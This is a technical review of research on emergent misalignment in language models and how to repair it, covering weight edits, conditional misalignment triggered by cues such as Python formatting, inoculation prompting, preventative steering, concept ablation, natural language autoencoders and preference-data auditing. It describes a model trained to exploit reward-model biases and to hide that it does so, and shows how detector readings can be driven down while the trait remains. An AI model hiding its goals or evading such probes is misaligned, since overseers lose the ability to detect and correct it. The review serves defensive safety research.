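Without any further training, the test adds the persona direction back into the activations at increasing doses and compares the edited model with the unedited one. If the edit removed the persona, the edited model should need a larger dose than the unedited one before it starts to prefer misaligned answers, or its preference should rise more slowly with the dose. If the edit only hid the persona, both models should respond to the doses in the same way.

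Nadaf defined the onset as the smallest tested dose that raised a model's margin by more than 4 above its own starting value. The edited and unedited models both reached it at a dose of 0.15, meaning an added vector 15% as long as a typical activation. Beyond that, the edited model's margin rose by 76 per unit of dose, compared with 63 for the unedited model. A random direction had almost no effect on the edited model. By this test, the edit had suppressed the persona without removing it.

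The persona might also have moved to a new direction, in which case adding the old one would be the wrong test. To check, Nadaf extracted the direction again from the edited model. About 97% of the new direction lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared, and it pointed almost exactly the same way as the old one.

Nadaf describes this as the persona having "re-formed", but the weights did not change after the edit, because no further training took place. The 97% describes the activations. When the edited model reads text by a supposedly reckless writer, the persona still appears in its old place in the residual stream. The edit changed only six of the 96 matrices that write into the stream, so the others could still write the persona. Nadaf reports no control for the 97%, such as the same measurement after deleting a random subspace.

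The dose comparison has a similar weakness. The vector is added directly to the residual stream, so the test mainly measures whether later layers still respond to the persona. The edit was unlikely to change that response, because it only limited what a few matrices write. The comparison with the unedited model is still essential, since adding the persona makes even the original model misaligned.

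Nadaf's experiment edited a model that was still aligned. It shows that this edit leaves the persona available, but it doesn't show how well a similar edit would repair a model that was already misaligned. A more demanding test would start from a misaligned model and edit every matrix that writes into the residual stream.

All three edits also take directions for the persona found in the activations and remove them from the weight matrices' outputs. Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to change the weights mostly along other directions. Nadaf identified eight of these other directions from the three published misaligned models. About 17% of the weight change in a new fine-tune lay along them, compared with 0.16% expected by chance.

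Blocking these eight directions during fine-tuning lowered the margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also became much less likely to write villain dialogue or explain malware. Nadaf never tried deleting these directions after training, so the three failed edits do not show that every weight edit would fail. The results come from one author and one model, and Nadaf did not test the weight edits on generated answers.

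### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

A model can also appear repaired because the test prompts don't elicit the misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled programming tasks. Dubiński and colleagues later found that this difference persists after three common remedies, none of which relies on interpretability. They call the remaining problem conditional misalignment.

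One remedy is to mix the bad examples with harmless ones, but this can leave misalignment that general questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to general questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and to 25% for one trained on 90%.

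The trigger doesn't have to be related to programming. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These answers were harmful in general, not just about food.

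Later training on harmless data, which worked so quickly for Wang and colleagues, did better, greatly reducing misaligned answers without eliminating them. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the insecure-code model gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%. Most of these answers came from two of the eight questions.

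Safety training can leave more misalignment behind when a model became misaligned through more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment with models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

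The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that explains the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The developer leaves the instruction out after training, hoping the behaviour will disappear with it. Inoculation prompting greatly reduced misalignment on general questions, but other instructions could bring it back, including the harmless "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

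Even instructions that meant the opposite of the one used in training could trigger the persona. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that led it to identify as Hitler, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to those examples. Without any instruction, most of the trained models almost never called themselves Hitler. With the training instruction, they did so nearly every time, and some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

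Some versions of inoculation prompting left less misalignment behind. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers to prompts with the exact training instruction were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. With similar but differently worded instructions, none were. In another model, including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced misalignment. These experiments were small and used ordinary fine-tuning, so the rates may differ in a developer's full training process.

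The educational control from the original insecure-code experiment had the same problem. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions, but when the question came with a similar classroom explanation, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Stating a good reason in the training data can therefore limit where misalignment appears without preventing it.

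Given these results, the average rate of misbehavior is a poor measure of a repair. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's requests resemble the bad training data, and that the model misbehaves on a quarter of those and on nothing else. Its average rate is 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.25%. A test of 400 typical requests would find about one bad answer, and a test with only general questions would find none. But if a company builds a programming assistant on the same model, nearly every request may resemble that data, and the rate could approach 25%.

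A developer who knows what the bad data looked like can test the model separately on prompts that resemble it. The model that Nadaf fine-tuned with projection passed a simple version of this test, giving no reckless answers even to questions about finance. This part of Nadaf's evaluation was small, with 236 scored answers to ten groups of questions, and it did not vary the format or instructions as Dubiński and colleagues did. Nadaf also gave one of the weight-edited models an inoculation-style prompt, and its preference for misaligned answers rose. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent on whether the rise passed the threshold for onset.

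Without access to the training data, a tester is unlikely to think of triggers such as fishing trips or Python strings. Internal measurements might help. The toxic persona feature became stronger in GPT-4o even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the ordinary test found no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code misbehaved when asked for Python strings. However, the two experiments used different harmless data, and neither measured the feature in a model known to be conditionally misaligned. It remains to be tested whether the feature would reveal the problem before someone finds the trigger.

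## Keeping an unwanted trait out during fine-tuning

A developer who suspects that training data will teach a bad trait can intervene before the model learns it. Nadaf's projection did this for a misaligned persona, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Two methods from 2025 also use a known direction while the model trains. Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's direction to the activations, and concept ablation fine-tuning removes it. The developer switches off either intervention once training ends.

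### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, in a project with Anthropic. These vectors steer a model towards traits such as evil, sycophancy (flattering the user) or making up facts. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute them. A model answers the same questions under prompts that ask for the trait and prompts that ask for its opposite. A second language model scores the answers and discards those that don't fit their prompt. The difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers gives a vector v for each layer.

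Drake and Eberstadt followed this recipe for "evil" in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using five pairs of opposing prompts and 20 questions, with ten answers to each combination of prompt and question. This gave 1,000 answers on each side, of which 479 evil and 996 ethical ones passed the filter.

Preventative steering adds the vector v, scaled by ε, to the activations at every token during fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the vector at layer 20 with ε = 2. The training data consisted of intensely evil answers, such as advice on breaking someone's mental resistance through manipulation. A language model then rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions were, from 0 to 100. The average score was 91.7 without the vector and 33.3 with it.

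The choice of vector mattered. With a random vector of the same length, the score was still 98% of its undefended level, and with a sycophancy vector it was 95%. If the model had merely learned to misbehave whenever its activations contained something unusual, these vectors should have worked too.

### Why adding a trait can leave less of it

As a made-up example, suppose the training answers fit a reading of 5 along v and the model's own reading is 1. Let r be the reading that later layers receive, and let the loss be ½(5 − r)². Training then pushes the reading by an amount proportional to 5 − r.

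| Intervention during training | Reading at the start | Push from training | Model's own reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| Add 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 9 | 10 | −5 | −4 |
| Subtract 3 | −2 | +7 | 8 |
| Delete the direction | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding 4 along the trait direction supplies all of the trait that the training answers require, so training doesn't push the model to change. Adding 9 supplies more than the answers require, so the model learns to offset the excess and ends up with less of the trait than it started with once the developer removes the vector. If the developer instead deletes the direction, later layers receive zero along it whatever the model does, so the model can't reduce the loss by changing its own value along that direction.

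Grant and colleagues measured this push in the real model. Without steering, the first training steps on evil data pushed the activations towards the persona vector, with an average cosine of 0.0122 between the push and the vector. When they added the vector, the average cosine became −0.0214, which means these steps pushed the activations away from it. Both cosines are small because most of the training signal points in other directions.

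They then changed the training signal directly instead of adding a vector. Forcing the signal's component along v to point away from the trait in every layer reduced the evil score after one pass through the data from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards the trait gave a model trained on harmless data a score of 97.7, but badly damaged coherence. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect.

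Deleting that component from the training signal also had almost no effect, leaving a score of 89.6. The model could still learn the trait through other directions. Nadaf's projection of the weight updates failed in a similar way.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) calls the shared logic "explaining away" and extends it to preference training. If an intervention already makes the trait likely, training no longer pushes the model to make it more likely. This explains only part of why preventative steering works. At low strengths the persona vector made the evil answers easier to predict, but at ε = 2 it raised the loss from 3.70 to 3.97. Its protection kept improving at strengths where the loss was rising, as in the table row where the developer adds 9.

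The method works better for some traits than for others. In the same Qwen model, it lowered the score for making up facts only from 99.3 to 86.0. Measuring the push before training takes little compute and can warn of such failures, but not reliably, since the vector for making up facts had shifted the push strongly and the score still fell only this much.

### Deleting a concept during training

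Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It requires a set of directions for the unwanted concept. Candidate directions can come from an SAE or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A person or a language model looks at the texts that activate each candidate and selects the directions that match the unwanted concept.

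With the selected directions as the columns of V, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, every forward pass during training replaces h with

h′ = (I − VVᵀ)h

This is the projection used for a single direction, applied to several at once. It also changes the training signal, because the gradient has to pass back through the same operation:

∂L/∂h = (I − VVᵀ) ∂L/∂h′

Projecting a concept out of the model's activations during fine-tuning prevents later layers from using it and gives earlier layers no signal to produce more of it. After training, the developer removes the projection and tests the model without it.

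Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They tried a simpler version that needs no search through candidates. It uses a single direction, the difference between a misaligned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

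They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with LoRA, three times for each condition. On average, 5.1% of answers to general questions were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.2% after fine-tuning with the direction deleted, and 5.0% after fine-tuning with a random direction deleted. The model trained with the direction deleted kept most of the narrow skill, since 8.0% of its code was insecure, compared with 10.4% with the random deletion. Deleting a direction during training therefore doesn't necessarily remove the trained behaviour, although it did in Nadaf's experiment.

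### Doing the same with words

Inoculation prompting works in the same way, but uses a temporary instruction instead of the vector. When the training data contains code written only to pass particular tests, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest the instruction "Your code should only work on the provided test case" in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They propose trying several instructions on the original model and using the one that best brings out the unwanted behaviour.

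Grant and colleagues made a version of the evil data written entirely in capital letters, a harmless habit that a defence blocking only the evil trait would have let the model learn. They compared the two methods at settings that interfered about equally with this habit. The table also shows how far fine-tuning moved the model's own reading along the evil vector.

| Intervention | Evil score, milder data | Evil score, intense data | Text in capitals (%) | Change in reading |
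|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 91.7 | 99.4 | +5.7 |
| Preventative steering | 1.3 | 33.3 | 50.8 | −7.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 2.0 | 31.6 | 54.8 | +2.2 |

Both methods blocked about half of the harmless habit of writing in capitals. Stronger settings prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning that habit.

The last column shows a problem with using the persona vector as a detector after fine-tuning. The two defended models behaved about equally badly on the intense data, but the reading rose for one and fell for the steered model. The lower reading suggested that the steered model was less evil than before fine-tuning, although it scored 33.3 for evil and a model trained on harmless data scored zero. Preventative steering trains the model to lower this reading, so only the scores from the written answers are a held-out measure here, and a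 threshold set on the original model could miss what remains of the trait.

The methods' results differed more when the model was already evil. Grant and colleagues continued training a model on the intense data it had already been fine-tuned on. Compared with undefended training, preventative steering lowered its evil score by 61.0 points, while inoculation with a set of three prompts lowered it by 0.7. A single fixed prompt worked somewhat better in a milder case, but still much worse than steering. A developer who discovers a trait late therefore has more reason to use steering.

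Inoculated models can also still show the trait under other prompts, as Dubiński and colleagues found. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had reported this for models trained on insecure code, in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write secure code" brought back some of it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait, to reduce the range of prompts that trigger it. The clean examples get neutral, unrelated or negated prompts instead.

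In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. They first train this adapter to produce the unwanted trait and freeze it. They then train a second adapter on the real task while the first is attached, and discard the first before release. This can work for traits that no prompt brings out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. In three set-ups where inoculation prompting created hidden triggers, tests found none with the basic version of the adapter.

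Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine set-ups where the training data combined a trait to learn with one to avoid. In one set-up, the model was trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. This design makes it possible to detect methods that prevent misalignment only by preventing learning. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave better trade-offs than CAFT, and the adapters did better still. The results varied greatly between set-ups, and the confidence intervals were too wide to show how large the adapters' advantage is.

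### When steering away backfires

Subtracting the persona during training can make a model more misaligned when the subtraction is later removed. Drake and Eberstadt trained models on bad medical advice with full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. They subtracted the persona direction at three layers during training, then tested the models without the subtraction. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

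These are averages over three training runs per model, and the rate rose in every run. Subtracting a random direction of the same length did not raise misalignment in either model, so merely disturbing the activations cannot explain the increase.

The result is consistent with preventative steering, which uses the same mechanism in reverse. In the made-up example, subtracting 3 forces the model to learn a reading of 8 to fit the data, and the reading stays at 8 when the subtraction stops. It is harder to explain why deleting a persona helps when subtracting it does harm, because the experiments differ in several ways.

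| Experiment | Training data | Training method | Intervention | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt, 7B | Bad medical advice | Full fine-tuning | Subtract one direction | 24.2 → 49.7 |
| Drake and Eberstadt, 32B | Bad medical advice | Full fine-tuning | Subtract one direction | 19.2 → 28.4 |
| Drake and Eberstadt, 32B | Insecure code | LoRA | Delete one direction | 5.1 → 1.2 |
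| Nadaf, 14B | Risky financial advice | LoRA | Delete up to four directions per layer | 27.7 → 0.0 |

The type of intervention alone could explain the difference. A model can offset a fixed subtraction by producing more of the persona, but a projection removes everything the model produces along the persona direction.

Drake and Eberstadt give the training data a larger role. In their account, the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code, where nothing in the examples is openly harmful. Without the shortcut, the model learns only the narrow skill. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, and they argue that the persona is part of a broader solution that training will rebuild. They warn that removing the persona direction could backfire on such data. But they tested deletion only on insecure code, and Nadaf's deletion succeeded on financial advice that was just as openly harmful.

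The training method may also matter. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32B model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, while training on bad medical advice led to them more than 20% of the time with either method. Full fine-tuning may give a model more ways to learn the trait without the deleted direction. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test subtraction and deletion on the same data with the same training method.

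Researchers also find the direction in different ways, and a vector that can produce a trait is not necessarily the one to delete. Drake and Eberstadt's persona vector for evil, built with Chen's method, overlapped only partly with the direction they took from misaligned answers. Adding the persona vector to the original 32B model raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 11.5%, while adding the other direction, scaled to the same length, left it at zero. But deleting a misaligned model's own direction at run time halved its misalignment, while deleting the persona vector did not reduce it.

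### Side effects of steering

Preventative steering deliberately makes the model worse while it trains, so some of the trait might remain after training. Drake and Eberstadt found no sign of this when they added the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code. Afterwards, 12 of 2,400 answers were misaligned, the same number as without steering.

A steering vector that stays in place at run time can do a great deal of harm. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's on the same programming requests. They then added this average to the original model's activations at run time. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, and gave them more often overall than the fine-tuned model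 did. Very strong steering made its output break down instead.

Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether a model will comply, whereas the original tests for emergent misalignment used harmless questions. Cao and colleagues also did not test steering during training. Their result is mainly a warning about run-time steering, where a vector built from a narrow task can weaken unrelated safeguards.

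Preventative steering can change those safeguards too, even though the developer removes the vector. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers or on answers with made-up facts. Fine-tuning without steering raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy scores ended between 28% and 76%, and scores for making up facts ended between 70% and 95%. MMLU accuracy and coherence hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have seen no side effects.

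The vector affected refusals much more than the trait it was meant to control. After training on made-up facts, the three models complied with 61% to 91% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. With steering, they complied with 4% to 22%. The vector may have counteracted damage that the training data had done to the models' safeguards.

Other side effects were unwelcome. With the sycophancy vector, the Llama model's compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. The larger Qwen model showed no overall change on HarmBench, but its compliance with unsafe prompts on another benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

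## Tracing a fault to its training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Anthropic searched the training data and found examples that could explain this. Preventative steering and CAFT instead deal with an unwanted trait by changing how a model learns from its data.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes one of the prompts. A distressed user, awake at 3 AM, wrote in English about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. A tool that describes activations in words produced a description mentioning Russian at "next", several words before "vodka", the seemingly obvious cue. Its description at "sitting", also before "vodka", included the phrase "broken English, likely translated from Russian".

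### Turning activations into text

The system card calls this tool an activation oracle. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explained how it works and named it a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Where an SAE gives a list of features that someone still has to interpret, an NLA writes a few short paragraphs of ordinary text. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

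- The verbaliser receives one activation h in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description z.
- The reconstructor reads only z and tries to reproduce h.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction R(z):

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as the reward for each description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

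FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached values between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To make them readable from the start, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both halves of the NLA on these guesses, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without this step, some runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs showed little sign of hiding information in the exact wording of the descriptions, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

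### From a guess about the user to faulty examples

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the NLA's descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the Russian example, the model still answered in Russian. It seemed to infer the user's first language from very weak cues and reply in it.

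This suggested that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. A model trained on these pairs would have to predict a Russian answer to an English prompt, and could do so only by picking up small signs that the user was Russian despite the English text. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

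Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter post about the method, states that this data caused the switching. The paper more cautiously treats the data as corroborating the hypothesis. Anthropic does not report a direct test, which would train one model with the faulty pairs and another without them. The published evidence for any repair is much weaker than the evidence for the diagnosis. Anthropic does not report whether it corrected the pairs, deleted them or fixed the problem in some other way. The system card attributes the switching to earlier versions of the model, but its account of the case gives no rate for the released version.

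### Descriptions that are partly made up

NLAs often confabulate, or invent details. One description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs are right about the theme of a text more often than about names or quotations. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true, so the persistent references to Russian were better evidence than a single mention would have been.

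The problem is severe in the NLAs that Anthropic released for models with public weights. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions into separate claims and compared each with the text the model had read. Across the four NLAs, 76% to 93% of claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. The descriptions still carried a lot of information. A language model given only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

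However, an unsupported claim may still be true of the model. The words "likely translated from Russian" had no direct support in the user's message either, yet they turned out to be a useful clue. Comparing a description with the text exposes invented quotations, but it can't show whether the model inferred something the text doesn't state.

Better reconstruction doesn't solve this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a supporting experiment by Zhang and Turner. They first trained one NLA to make implausible claims, and it finished with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. Training also lowered the standard NLA's plausibility score from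 21% to 7.6%.

More training can make the descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), scores on two tests improved early and then fell while the reconstruction reward kept rising. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased along with reconstruction quality in three models. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly constant.

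The language-switching diagnosis therefore depends on checks that do not use the NLA. An SAE feature for Russia also began to activate at "next", which confirmed that the activations contained this information. The champagne test showed that vodka was not a necessary cue. The training data was the most independent check, because the researchers could read the examples without any interpretability tool.

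### Searching for a planted motive

A hidden motive is harder to find than a fault like Claude answering in the wrong language, because the behaviour it causes may look like a collection of unrelated habits. To study this problem for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model tries to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training, by exploiting their errors.

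The model acquired this motive in two stages. First, it trained on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could question the model and use tools, and it succeeded if it identified the motive behind the habits. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. An SAE revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found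 phrases such as "known reward model biases" in the NLA's descriptions.

The success rate depended on choices that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to guess. An NLA trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but no mention of reward models. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from inside the model, which is the kind of evidence an NLA provides.

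Searching the training data worked well when the agents looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did better than agents that could search all the data, which mostly searched the later stages because they expected to find the problem there. With only the first-stage documents, a search for "reward model" found the fictional study almost immediately, and an NLA gave no extra help. Each run ended when the agent submitted its report, so the experiment tested diagnosis but not repair.

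### What preference data teaches

An auditor can also begin with the data and predict what a model will learn from it. Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire did this for preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The data does not record why an answer was chosen, so the model may learn any trait that is more common in the chosen answers.

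They analysed Dolci, a public dataset from the Allen Institute for AI with about 260,000 such pairs, in four steps:

1. Run an SAE over both answers in every pair, and group features that tend to activate together.
2. Group the pairs by topic, according to the features that appear in either answer.
3. For each group of features, score every pair by how many more of the features appear in the chosen answer than in the rejected one.
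4. Compare the average score within a topic with the average outside it.

Suppose refusal features have an average score of −0.3 on dangerous requests and 0.1 elsewhere. The difference of −0.4 suggests that training on the data makes the model refuse dangerous requests less often. The grouping in step 2 doesn't use which answer won, because otherwise it would already contain the pattern that step 4 is meant to detect. The comparison in step 4 corrects for general differences, such as chosen answers being longer and therefore activating more features of every kind.

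To test these predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured which features became more common in its answers. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes. Predictions from a second version of the analysis, which groups pairs by their prompts, accounted for 58%. This version looks for rarer patterns, often found in only about 0.1% of the data.

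Some of the patterns were clearly undesirable. Dolci contained pairs that rewarded answers to unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after training on it. Other pairs rewarded objectionable fan fiction, flattering replies to speculative physics, knowledge of which benchmark a question came from, and links in answers on sensitive topics. Almost all the links the trained model produced were made up.

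### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Once an auditor has found an unwanted concept, the developer can try to stop training from rewarding it. For a single prompt, preference training looks for answer probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first term is the average reward. The second penalises drift from the original model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

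log π\*(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Bhalla and colleagues then treat the reward as a sum of separate contributions from concepts such as accuracy, politeness and flattery. Each contribution raises or lowers the log-probability of an answer independently. If a probe or SAE feature gives a score s for the unwanted concept, the developer can subtract it:

r′ = r − λs

When s matches the concept's contribution exactly, λ = 1 cancels it. A larger λ pushes the model away from the concept.

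For example, take two answers that are equally likely at first, with β = 1. A plain answer has a reward of 1. A flattering one has a reward of 2, of which 1.5 comes from the flattery. Training on r raises the flattering answer's probability to e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. With λ = 1, the flattering answer's reward falls to 0.5 and its probability to 38%. With λ = 2, its reward is −1 and its probability is 12%.

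The developer can apply the same idea elsewhere. Filtering removes the examples or words that carry the concept. Inoculation prompting and steering explain the concept away, as they do in ordinary fine-tuning. For steering with DPO, the loss on one pair becomes

−log σ(βΔ + λA)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and A measures how much the steering vector already favours the chosen answer. At the start of training Δ is zero, and the push from the pair is proportional to σ(−λA). This is 0.5 without steering but only 0.12 when λA = 2, so the weights change less.

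### Planted traits and real data

Bhalla and colleagues first tested these methods on five traits that they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of bringing up goblins. To plant a trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in an initial fine-tuning dataset to show it, and added it to the chosen answers for 5% of the prompts in the preference data. This was enough to produce all five traits, and goblins came up in half of the answers on one set of test prompts.

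All four methods substantially reduced the traits when applied during preference training. Filtering individual words was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which do not depend on particular words. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers knew each trait in advance and could compute its direction from separate examples.

The methods had more mixed results on the unwanted patterns already in Dolci. Targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text, also reduced the model's use of tables, emojis and dashes. Scores from SAE features caused fewer of these side effects but reduced the targeted formatting less. One explanation is that an SAE may split "bold text" into several narrow features, so a developer who selects only some of them misses the rest.

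Correcting the reward worked best for restoring refusals of harmful requests. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only this method fairly consistently increased these refusals without also making the models refuse harmless requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

When the researchers steered towards refusal on the chosen answers, the refusal vector had less effect on the finished model. A new vector computed from that model was also weaker, but by a smaller amount. Steering on the rejected answers preserved the vector's effect better and gave better results. A developer who planned to check the finished model with the same vector would need to know whether training had steered on the chosen or the rejected answers.

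The rare patterns were the hardest to correct. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce the physics flattery, the fan fiction, the benchmark knowledge and the made-up links. The best method lowered all four on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable.

Two of these failures show that a cause can lie outside the data that a developer is correcting. After the researchers filtered the fan fiction out of the preference data, training still increased the behaviour. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier training stage. Flattery was also common before preference training, and raising λ never reduced it much below that starting level. Very large values of λ lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks instead.

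### Looking for the source of a misaligned persona

Researchers can search for the cause of a fault as far back as the web pages in a model's pretraining data. In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues tried to find the kind of text that gave rise to the persona features that control emergent misalignment. They collected a million web documents from an open training corpus and ranked them by how strongly each activated 23 of these features. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

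Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not produce a coherent misaligned model. Even after the researchers cleaned up the documents and paired them with suitable prompts, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in Gemma 3 27B, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent.

They then had GPT-4o mini write new prompts and answers based on the same documents. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent answers less than 10% of the time. When the new examples were based on random documents instead, the misalignment rate was 4.0%. Both the content of the documents and their form therefore mattered, but the experiment does not show whether the effect of form came from the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style.

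These results do not identify the documents from which the models learned their personas. The companies behind the four models have not published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues used the open corpus instead. A document can also activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. To test whether such documents are a cause, they would have to train a model without them, and they did not have enough compute to do so.

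### What a data repair requires

Correcting the data, unlike training against a detector, doesn't reward the model for changing the detector's output. This is an important advantage. If Anthropic replaced the mismatched language pairs and retrained the model, the NLA could therefore help check the result, subject to its usual errors. The check would be less independent if a developer kept adjusting the data until the NLA's descriptions looked right, because the developer would then be using the NLA to select the model.

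Subtracting a probe's score from the reward makes the probe part of the training objective. In DPO the answers are fixed, so if a frozen copy of the model scores them, the model being trained cannot lower the scores by changing its own activations. It could still learn forms of the concept that the probe misses, so the developer needs a second way to measure the concept. For formatting, Bhalla and colleagues searched the answers for bold text, tables and the other features.

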